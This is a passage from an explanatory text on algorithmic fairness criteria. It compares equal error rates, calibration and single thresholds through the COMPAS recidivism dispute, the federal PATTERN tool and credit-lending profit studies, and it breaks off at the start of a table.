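To see how large the loss might be in practice, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida. They fitted their own model of the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model left out race, and including it did not improve the predictions. For each criterion, they then found the thresholds that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. They averaged the results over 100 random divisions of the data.

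| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the court would release the person under a single threshold. Under predictive equality, a court with 1,000 defendants would detain 300, and about 42 of those detained would be low-risk people held in place of people at higher risk. The 7% rise is relative to the violent crime that released defendants would commit under a single threshold.

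A single threshold also has a drawback, because it would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The estimates cover predictive equality but not equalised odds. Any rule that satisfies equalised odds also satisfies predictive equality, so with the same risk estimates and detention rate it could not prevent more crime than the best rule that has to satisfy only predictive equality. The paper does not estimate how much less it would prevent. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates, but it did not pass. The Broward figures would be a weak basis for judging such a law elsewhere, because they come from one county, have no published margins of error and measure crime by arrests.

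Corbett-Davies and Goel used the same county to argue that equalising false positive rates can hurt both groups. If the best threshold is 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the rates is to set thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.) White defendants then face too strict a standard, and Black communities suffer more crime because the standard for Black defendants is too lenient. The claimed harm is to Black communities as a whole, though a Black defendant with a 28% risk is clearly better off going home than to jail.

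### Policies that are worse on every stated goal

Decision makers often have more than one goal. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues imagine a college admissions committee whose members want a well-prepared class and more students from a disadvantaged group. The members disagree about how much each goal matters, but all prefer more of both. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if the college could carry out another policy, with the same number of places, that every member would prefer.

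The best policies for such a committee set one threshold per group. With two groups, filling the available places and equalising true positive rates together determine both thresholds, so false positive rates will match only by coincidence. To satisfy equalised odds, the college must usually reject some applicants while admitting less prepared ones from the same group. Reversing those decisions would improve the class without changing its diversity, and the college could give up part of the improvement to admit more disadvantaged students.

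The main theorem concerns "counterfactual" equalised odds, in which the outcome is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. An appendix gives a similar result for ordinary equalised odds. The theorem requires that committee members agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each group, and that applicants' value varies continuously. Under these conditions, equalised odds leads to a strongly dominated policy for "almost every" distribution of applicants, meaning that exceptions exist but a randomly chosen distribution has zero probability of being one.

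The result does not extend to predictive equality or demographic parity. Each adds only one condition to the limit on places, so two thresholds can sometimes satisfy both that condition and the limit without making the committee worse off.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues show that even a weaker criterion can backfire, using data modelled on the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black hospital patients. The hospital has about 1,000 places in a programme for people with complex medical needs and looks for patients likely to have high medical costs.

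| Rule | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol the patients most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Equalise false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the first rule missed a smaller share of high-cost patients among them than among white patients. Equalising the error rates meant raising the threshold for Black patients and lowering it for white patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern was reversed, and equalising the rates enrolled more Black patients. One could therefore require equal error rates only where the minority has the higher error rate. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues reply that this gives no reason to prefer a policy that exactly equalises the rates over other policies that also enrol more Black patients.

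The dominance theorem does not show how much a college would lose. The loss could be tiny, and allowing slightly unequal error rates might remove it. The theorem also covers only the goals on the committee's list. Someone who also wants capable applicants to have equal chances, whatever their group, might not prefer the alternative policy.

This argument supports choosing thresholds by their consequences, which may include a more diverse class. It does not support a single threshold in every case, because the better policies may use different thresholds for different groups.

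### What a single threshold assumes

The case for one threshold assumes that detention does equal harm to everyone. Suppose it does more harm in group A, perhaps because more of A's defendants are single parents, so that detaining one of them does as much harm as 0.65 crimes instead of 0.5. The court should then release A's defendants who have a 60% risk and continue to detain B's defendants with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that unequal harms can justify different thresholds. But these thresholds would produce false positive rates of 0% in A and 11.1% in B, so this objection to a single threshold is not an argument for equalised odds.

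It also matters whose costs and benefits are counted. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect decision makers' interests, such as profit, instead of those of disadvantaged groups. A bank that applies its most profitable threshold to everyone may still refuse loans that would benefit society. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this difference, and their argument for a common threshold assumes that someone has already decided how to weigh private and public interests.

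Error rates may sometimes reflect people's interests better than this debate suggests. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) shows that statistical criteria have no general connection to welfare. But it also identifies conditions under which equal error rates amount to "envy-freeness", meaning that nobody would prefer to be treated as a member of another group.

The case for a single threshold also depends on accurate risk estimates. In Broward County, about 55% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men. A common threshold on that score would therefore hold women to a stricter standard. Including gender in the model can correct this error, but not bias in the recorded outcomes, such as unequal chances of arrest for the same offence.

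Long-run effects, which immediate utility does not include, may also favour different thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a theoretical model of employment in which easier standards for an under-represented group encourage its members to invest in training, until separate standards are no longer needed. They also suggest that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth over time.

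The quality of information is a harder problem because it can move error rates in either direction. The court released everyone in group C because each had an estimated risk of 40%. With better information, it might find that half have a 20% risk and half a 60% risk, as in group A. C's false positive rate would then rise from zero to 33.3%. In the diabetes example, poor information has the opposite effect. When Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues added errors to the age and body-mass data for Asian patients, the share above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%, although the risk estimates remained calibrated.

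Corbett-Davies and Goel use this point to dispute Hardt and colleagues' claim that requiring equal error rates encourages better data. In Broward County, they measured how well the scores predicted reoffending by the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so worse predictions did not explain the higher false positive rate for Black defendants. When they discarded information about Black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only after the figure fell to 0.57.

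This shows that an institution can meet predictive equality by making its predictions worse, and that a gap in error rates can have causes other than poor data. Poor data on one group can also cause a gap, as it did in the lender example, and a single threshold does not prevent that.

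## The dispute over COMPAS and other recidivism scores

The best-known argument about equal error rates began with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), by the investigative news organisation ProPublica. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS gave higher-risk ratings to Black people almost twice as often as to white people. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, replied that a rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides used the same data but disagreed about what a gap in error rates shows.

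### What COMPAS is and who uses it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from 1998 and had been used to assess more than one million offenders by 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Judges consult such scores when deciding on bail and sometimes on sentences, and parole boards consult them when deciding on release (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, 2026).

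COMPAS uses answers to 137 questions put to defendants after arrest. The questions include whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many friends take illegal drugs, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on another risk tool. Northpointe, now called Equivant, keeps the formula secret. The company says that its predictions use only six of the data points, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

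Broward County, Florida, mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp object in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) that Northpointe designed the recidivism scores for people on supervision after their cases had ended, and that COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial failures. If so, the county's choice of scale is partly to blame for bad results.

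### Two fractions from one table

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. Reporters matched them to court records by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases at random, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They calculated error rates for 7,214 people and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores.

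| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica compared the scores of defendants who had the same outcome. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, 805 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the rate was 23% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, at 48% compared with 28% for Black defendants.

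Northpointe grouped defendants by score and measured how often each score was wrong. Of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk score, the same 805 did not reoffend, so the score was wrong 37% of the time. For white defendants it was wrong 41% of the time (349 of 854), which made COMPAS slightly harsher on white defendants by this measure. Among defendants with a low score, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended, so the errors in low scores also favoured Black defendants.

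Equalised odds compares ProPublica's fraction, and predictive parity compares Northpointe's. Chouldechova's equation, which expresses the false positive rate as a product of three terms, shows how the two fractions are connected in these data.

| Term | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders per non-reoffender | 1.06 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| Wrong higher-risk ratings per correct one | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
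| True positive rate | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.38 |
| False positive rate (product of the three) | 0.45 | 0.23 | 1.91 |

The difference in recorded reoffending contributes most to the gap in false positive rates. Black reoffenders were also more likely to score 5 or above (a higher true positive rate), which widens the gap, while the slightly better predictive value for Black defendants narrows it. This arithmetic does not explain why the recorded rates differ. But given that difference, a score with roughly equal predictive values would be expected to produce a large gap in false positive rates, even if nobody had designed it to treat Black defendants more harshly.

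### The tests that critics preferred

Flores and colleagues reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants using standards from educational and psychological testing. They first measured the AUC, which is how often COMPAS ranks a reoffender above a non-reoffender. It was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. They then compared the two groups' reoffending within each risk category.

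| COMPAS category | Black defendants who reoffended | White defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Adding race to a statistical model that already included the score, age and sex did not significantly improve its predictions. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score meant roughly the same for both races and reported finding no evidence of racial bias.

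Flores and colleagues showed that COMPAS passes a different test from equal error rates, but their own tables still contain the gap that ProPublica reported, with false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. They objected that ProPublica should also have tried a stricter cut-off, counting only high scores as positive. That cut-off lowers the rates to 14% and 5% but doesn't remove the gap. The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, while the ratio rises from about two to almost three.

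COMPAS is not calibrated by sex, since women in Broward County reoffended less often than men with similar scores. Northpointe sells a version for women, but the county did not use it.

### Whether race itself raises the score

ProPublica had also found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same sex and similar age, with similar criminal records and the same later outcome. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cited this result to rebut the charge that the reporters had ignored base rates. Flores and colleagues thought the analysis was backwards because it used a later event, reoffending, to predict an earlier score.

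Equalised odds requires comparing people with the same outcome, so the order of events does not invalidate the comparison. However, the comparison includes only a few facts about each defendant. Defendants of the same age with the same number of earlier offences may have answered the COMPAS questions differently, and those answers are not in the public file. The 45% difference could reflect race, or omitted risk factors that are more common among Black defendants.

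The reporters' second argument was mistaken. They divided the true positive rate by the false positive rate to get a "likelihood ratio", which was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. From this they inferred that a white defendant with a higher-risk score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows the opposite: 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants with such scores. A likelihood ratio measures how much a higher-risk score should raise the odds of reoffending, and in these data the odds start higher for Black defendants.

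Cofone and Khern-am-nuai re-examined the question using methods intended to separate cause from correlation. They conclude that race causes higher scores, and that models such as COMPAS amplify the bias already in their training data. They also argue that fairness constraints need not reduce accuracy if the recorded outcome, rearrest, is biased. However, they treat ProPublica's file as COMPAS's training data. Northpointe has never published that data, so when they separate the bias in the data from the bias added by the model, their results apply only to models fitted to the Broward records and cannot establish how much bias Northpointe's own model added.

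### An error in the data

ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could be followed for two full years. The reporters removed these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the file. Removing them lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%.

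| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Higher-risk ratings that proved right | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low ratings that proved right | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| All ratings that proved right | 63.8% | 62.4% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

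The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those people correctly. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra reoffenders had scores much like those of the other reoffenders.

The mistake therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding intact but changes the figures its critics relied on. After the correction, a higher-risk rating is wrong for 45% of the Black defendants who receive it and 51% of the white defendants who do. Northpointe had complained that ProPublica did not report overall accuracy, which was similar for the two races. In the corrected data, the gap in accuracy grows from about 3 points to 6.5. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both used the faulty file without noticing the problem, and Chouldechova's base rates of 51% and 39% come from it too.

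### Predictions by people who did not know the defendants' race

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people did. They recruited 400 people online and gave each 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, listing sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and learned after each answer whether they were right. They were correct 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

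The participants did not see the defendants' race, yet their false positive rate was 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. A gap can therefore arise without a secret formula or knowledge of a defendant's race. Criminal history is a likely cause, because it predicts reoffending and differs between the groups. This result weakens the claim that the gap in COMPAS scores must come from something unique to COMPAS, though the gap can still harm the people it affects.

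The finding about accuracy has not held up as a general rule. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got a similar result: 64% for participants and 65% for COMPAS. They then tried three other datasets, and the algorithms did better on all of them. For violent crime in Broward County, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Only 11% of the defendants in that test were arrested for a violent crime, so predicting no arrests at all would also be right 89% of the time. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared rankings, and the algorithms again did better, particularly when the descriptions contained more information. Judges usually have a lot of information and little feedback, so these conditions are closer to a courtroom than the original experiment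 was.

### A poor benchmark

ProPublica published its data, and computer scientists adopted them as a standard test for new fairness methods. Pleiss and colleagues, for example, tried their adjustments on COMPAS data, as did Jiang and Dobriban. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that the data are badly suited to this purpose. The choice of cut-off is arbitrary. Pretrial decisions concern only the period before a case closes, but the two-year follow-up also includes later arrests. Follow-up periods also differ between people who reoffended and people who did not.

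Researchers can also infer too much from good results on the benchmark. A method that halves an error gap in the Broward file has changed those predictions, but it might not reduce the number of people wrongly jailed if a court adopted it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this field, repeats advice against demonstrating new methods on COMPAS, because results presented without context could mislead the wider debate on criminal justice.

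### From the score to the judge's decision

A false positive in ProPublica's table is a mistaken higher-risk rating. Judges decide how to use the ratings, and the table does not record whether a judge detained the person or for how long. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai blur this distinction when they say ProPublica showed that COMPAS gives Black people longer probation or prison terms more often.

Equal error rates in a score can become unequal once judges act on it. Suppose a tool rates 20% of non-reoffenders as high risk in each of two groups, and judges detain everyone in group A with that rating but only half of those in group B. The tool satisfies predictive equality, but 20% of A's non-reoffenders and 10% of B's are detained. Judges could also narrow a gap in false positive rates by releasing more people from the group with the higher rate.

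Evidence on what judges actually do is limited. Barenstein cites a study by Bo Cowgill, based on the Broward data, which found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between COMPAS categories. This suggests that the labels had some influence on decisions. Bao and colleagues summarise research on other tools and places:

- Many judges ignore the recommendations, even where the stated aim is to reduce jail populations.
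- Some studies suggest that judges depart from predictions more often for Black people than for white people.
- Judges may also be more likely to override a recommendation to detain than one to release.

It is not yet clear whether these departures widen or narrow racial gaps in detention. A judge who departs from the tool's recommendations more often for Black defendants could be releasing people it recommended detaining or detaining people it recommended releasing.

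Local officials also decide which scores lead to which recommendation, and an audit of the scores alone would miss those decisions. In one comparison that Bao and colleagues cite, the predicted chance of rearrest for people labelled "high risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Kentucky releases some low-risk defendants automatically. Cook County, Illinois, recommended detention for people with the highest scores on the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool, although under the tool's guidelines it should never be used that way.

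### PATTERN in US federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Federal Bureau of Prisons to adopt a risk assessment and the Department of Justice to review it every year. The resulting tool, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), has separate scales for general and violent recidivism, with different versions for men and women. Each scale adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history and behaviour in prison, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk.

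The risk category directly affects how much credit a prisoner earns. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes or activities. Those who stay at minimum or low risk on both scales over two assessments earn another 5 days for every 30. Over 360 days of participation, someone wrongly placed in the medium category would lose 60 days of credit. Because the rules tie this benefit to the category, an official has much less room to correct a wrong score than in a bail hearing.

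The National Institute of Justice's first annual review, *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), documented mistakes in how officials had scored and coded the items. The Department of Justice rebuilt the tool, and version 1.3 came into use in April 2022. The institute's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 for the rebuilt tool. These are higher than those of COMPAS in Broward County, though the populations and follow-up periods differ.

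The reviewers test racial and ethnic neutrality by checking whether PATTERN ranks people well within each of five groups and whether people with the same score reoffend equally often across groups. The second check tests calibration, the criterion that defenders of COMPAS preferred. PATTERN failed it in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which followed 40,293 people released in the 2019 fiscal year. The general scales overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to white people. Earlier reviews had found the same problem, which was present in the original version, and rebuilding the tool had neither worsened nor solved it.

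This finding differs in kind from ProPublica's. COMPAS had unequal error rates, but Black defendants reoffended at least as often as white defendants with the same rating. On PATTERN's general scales, Black prisoners reoffend less often than white prisoners with the same rating. Someone who thinks unequal false positive rates prove nothing could still object to PATTERN, because it applies a stricter standard to Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners than to white prisoners with the same risk.

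One of the government's two responses came in April 2022, when the attorney general changed the cut-offs between categories on the general scales. The reviewers credit this change with reducing the tool's racial impact. Moving a cut-off can change how many people in each group qualify for the extra credits, but it leaves the scores miscalibrated. If 50% of white prisoners and 45% of Black prisoners with 42 points reoffended, moving the cut-off from 40 to 45 would put both groups in a lower category without changing either percentage.

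The second response is to change the outcome being predicted. PATTERN counts a rearrest or a return to federal custody as recidivism. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to measure reconviction instead. The reviewers thought this might reduce some of the overprediction, but in August 2024 they could not say when the data would be ready and had not yet shown that a tool trained on reconvictions would work.

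In *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment*, Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2023) present what they call the first external validation of PATTERN. Labrecque and Hester are also the consultants for the official 2024 review, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

### One tool in two countries

Researchers have tested the Level of Service Inventory, a commercial risk score, in the United States and Canada. According to ProPublica, a 2006 American study of 532 men in a work-release programme found that the score wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men. COMPAS was therefore not the first recidivism score to show such a gap. The 2006 study used the same kind of table that ProPublica later applied in Broward County.

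Canadian researchers who reviewed the tool in 2013 found that ethnic minorities had higher average scores, but that racial disparities appeared more consistently in the United States than in Canada. Average scores are weaker evidence than error rates because groups may differ in risk. But if the same tool produces different disparities in different countries, its formula probably doesn't fully explain them. The researchers suggested that bias within the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

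## What the criterion costs lenders and does for borrowers

Hardt and colleagues designed equalised odds with lending in mind. Its costs are easier to count in lending than in criminal justice, because a lender can put a price on every mistake. The benefit to borrowers is less obvious. Applicants who would have repaid lose an opportunity when they are refused, but borrowers who default can be left with debts and a worse credit record.

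### The FICO study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criterion on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, which they call FICO scores after the best-known American brand. The scores run from 300 to 850. They counted as a defaulter anyone who left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. They compared Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people.

Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a loan at the best rates, and 82% of people at that score did not default. The study therefore modelled a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of repaying. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a defaulter as it earns from a repayer (82/18). The table shows the highest profit this lender could make under each rule.

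| Rule | What must be equal across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score needed for a loan | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approved share of non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Approved shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approved share of everyone | 69.8% |

The first rule lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is at least 82%, so it applies the same risk threshold to everyone, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend. It needs a different score threshold for each group because people of different races with the same score did not default equally often. A lender that already ignores race would give up 6.5 points of profit by switching to equal opportunity, compared with 7.2 points for a lender using the first rule.

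Among people who would not default, Black people had a much harder time qualifying than white or Asian people under the race-blind rule, and an easier time under demographic parity.

### Why equalised odds costs more than equal opportunity

The credit scores predicted default most accurately for white people, who were the majority. Equal opportunity still lets a lender use that extra accuracy to turn away white applicants who would default. Equalised odds does not, because every group must have the same error rates as the group for which the lender predicts default least accurately.

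An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A lender has 9,000 applicants from a majority and 1,000 from a minority, and 80% of each group would repay. It earns 1 unit from each repayer and loses 4 on each defaulter. At the best threshold for the majority, the lender approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. The score is less accurate for the minority. With a strict threshold, the lender approves 60% of the minority's repayers and 8% of its defaulters, and with a lenient one, 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters.

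| Rule | Majority repayers and defaulters approved | Minority repayers and defaulters approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 10% | 60%, 8% | 5,456 |
| Equal opportunity | 80%, 10% | 80%, 30% | 5,440 |
| Equalised odds | 60%, 8% | 60%, 8% | 4,160 |

Equal opportunity costs the lender 0.3% of its profit and brings loans to 160 more minority applicants who would repay and 44 more who would default. Equalised odds costs it 24% of its profit, and its cheapest way to comply is to refuse 1,440 more majority applicants who would repay, some of them chosen at random. Minority applicants get exactly the loans they would have got with no rule. Hardt and colleagues found a milder effect in the FICO data, where equalised odds made the lender more cautious and loans slightly harder to get for non-defaulters in every group.

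The FICO percentages are a historical illustration and a poor guide to what a lender would lose today. The scores are old, and the percentages also depend on the definition of default. At a score of 620, the chance of defaulting on any existing account was 18%, but the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the first figure because it makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see. The lender in their example also sees only the score and the applicant's race, whereas a real lender would usually know the applicant's income too.

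### Later studies of lenders' profits

Many researchers have tried fairness methods on loan data without calculating profit. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* (2022) criticises an earlier method on these grounds, because a lender would have to show that it could stay in business while using the method.

In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) calculated profit for eight fairness methods on seven loan datasets, which ranged from 1,000 to 307,511 applicants. They compared applicants under 25 with older applicants, so the results may not apply to racial groups. The table shows the average results across the datasets for four of the methods and for a model trained only to predict repayment.

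| Method | How it works | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice remover | Penalises dependence on group during training | 4% lower | 9% narrower |
| Reweighing | Gives some past records more weight | 23% lower | 61% narrower |
| Reject option | Switches uncertain decisions in favour of the worse-off group | 31% lower | 75% narrower |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | Adjusts decisions by group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed | 60% lower | 11% wider |

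Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the most profitable model for each size of gap. Reducing the gap to below 0.2 cost 4.9% of profit on average, while removing it cost more than 35%. They conclude that lenders can reduce discrimination to a reasonable level fairly cheaply. However, a gap of 0.2 means the error rates may still differ by an average of 20 percentage points, which many people would not call reasonable.

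Their measure also averages the signed differences in false and true positive rates. Differences with opposite signs cancel out, so a model with a measured gap of zero may still violate equalised odds.

The formula may also explain why models with a small gap in error rates nearly always had similar approval rates for the two age groups (a correlation of 0.95). Kozodoi and colleagues infer from this result that a lender needs to track only one of these criteria. But when base rates are similar, the difference in approval rates is a weighted average of the same two differences, so the two measures would move together even if the underlying criteria did not.

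The poor result for post-processing conflicts with that of Cruz and Hardt, who found it at least as accurate as every rival method at any given gap in error rates. The small number of young applicants may partly explain the difference. In the smallest dataset, each set of adjustments was based on about 120 people, only about 23 of them under 25. Adjustments based on so few people can easily fail on new applicants. Cruz and Hardt also let post-processing stop at a chosen gap, whereas the version in this test tried to remove the gap completely.

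The two estimates of lost profit also assume different kinds of lending. The lender in the study by Kozodoi and colleagues earns about 27 cents per euro from a repayer and loses about 28 cents per euro on an average defaulter. A default therefore costs it about as much as a repayment earns, whereas in the FICO study a default costs 4.6 times what a repayment earns. The profit formula used by Kozodoi and colleagues counts a wrongly refused repayer twice, once as interest not earned and again as a cost, so the percentages do not match what a bank's accounts would show.

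Kozodoi and colleagues favour equalised odds because both kinds of mistake can hurt an applicant. Demographic parity may push loans towards people who will default, and predictive parity lets a lender refuse a larger share of those who would repay in one group than in another. The researchers also object that ordinary models built for profit already come close to satisfying predictive parity, although existing lending is arguably unfair. This objection is weak, because a criterion may be easy to meet and still be correct. Their results do confirm that the criteria conflict in practice, since the eight methods made the gap in predictive parity about two and a half times as large on average.

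### Thin credit files

In the FICO data, scores predicted default less accurately for each minority group than for white people. Hardt and colleagues point out that this difference in prediction does not mean the groups behave differently. One possible cause is thin credit files, which list few accounts and payments. A person may have a thin file because they are young, have recently immigrated or mostly pay in cash. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) is about the connection between noisy credit data and disparities in lending.

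The mechanism can operate even when the score is unbiased. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, half have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 65% chance, so 800 in each group would repay. The lender earns 18 units from a borrower who repays and loses 82 on one who defaults, so it breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of repaying. The data place people in the correct half 90% of the time in the group with full files, but only 55% of the time in the group with thin files.

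Among people who look safe on a full file, 92% repay, and the lender approves them. Among people who look safe on a thin file, only 81.5% repay, because nearly half of them belong in the riskier half. That rate is too low for the lender, so it refuses everyone with a thin file. It approves 460 of the 800 repayers with full files and none of the 800 with thin files, although the two groups are equally creditworthy and face the same risk threshold.

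| Policy for the thin-file group | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Profit from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing data, no fairness rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Existing data, equal opportunity | 460 | 107 | −484 |
| Slightly better data (correct 60% of the time) | 415 | 85 | 500 |
| Data as good as for full files | 460 | 40 | 5,000 |

Equal opportunity and full data get loans to the same number of repayers, but with full data 67 fewer people default and the lender makes money. The third row suggests why lenders may still be slow to collect better data. A small improvement in the data would get loans to most of these repayers, but the lender would earn only a tenth of what it would with full data, which might not cover the cost of collecting records such as rent payments.

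Better data can also cut a group's access to credit. If the lender broke even at a 78% repayment rate, it would approve everyone with a thin file, because even those who look risky repay 78.5% of the time. With full data, the lender could see which half is probably riskier and would refuse those 500 people, 340 of whom would have repaid. Thin files therefore hurt a group when the lender's standard is above the group's average chance of repaying, and can help it when the standard is below that average.

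### Equally accurate models with different gaps

A lender may be able to avoid some of the cost without new data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote Black and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that a prediction problem almost always has several possible models of equal accuracy. Researchers call this "model multiplicity". If two models make the same number of mistakes but distribute them differently between groups, the lender can choose the one with the smaller gap in error rates without losing accuracy.

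Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan apply for one, 800 in group A and 200 in group B. One model refuses 80 in A (10%) and 60 in B (30%). Another relies more on recent payments and less on the length of the credit history, and refuses 112 in A and 28 in B, or 14% of each group. Each model refuses 140 people who would repay. If both models also approve the same defaulters, and these are the same share of defaulters in each group, the second satisfies equalised odds at no cost to the lender.

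Under the second model, 32 more repayers in group A lose loans that the first model would have given them. The benefit for group B comes from them instead of from the lender. The first model is no more natural a starting point than the second, since a developer could have built either, but someone who disagrees might object to the change.

Equally accurate models can also yield different profits. In tests by Kozodoi and colleagues, the prejudice remover ranked applicants slightly better than the unconstrained model, but its profit was 4% lower. The disparate impact remover also ranked applicants slightly better and narrowed the gap by 4.5%, but profit fell by 11%. A search for alternatives should therefore compare models on profit as well as accuracy.

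Lenders have less room to choose between equally good models as models improve. If a lender knew each applicant's true chance of repaying given all its data, moving away from its most profitable threshold would generally cost money. The multiplicity of models is a reason to look for a better one before paying for a fairness rule, and to distrust cost estimates based on a single model, but it does not eliminate the cost.

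### When a loan makes the borrower worse off

Most studies of lenders' costs treat an approval as a benefit to the borrower. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked instead what happens to borrowers' credit scores afterwards. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, while a refusal leaves it unchanged. For a borrower with a chance p of repaying, the expected change is

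75p − 150(1 − p)

Borrowers gain from a loan on average only if their probability of repaying is above two-thirds (about 67%). A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs that probability to be at least 80%. Lending to people between 67% and 80% would therefore benefit them on average but lose the lender money. A fairness rule helps if it extends loans to these people, but does harm if it also extends them to people much less likely to repay.

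The table's example is a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, 630 of whom would repay. The lender approves them in order, starting with the safest.

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected change per loan | Share of the group's repayers approved so far | Average change across the group so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
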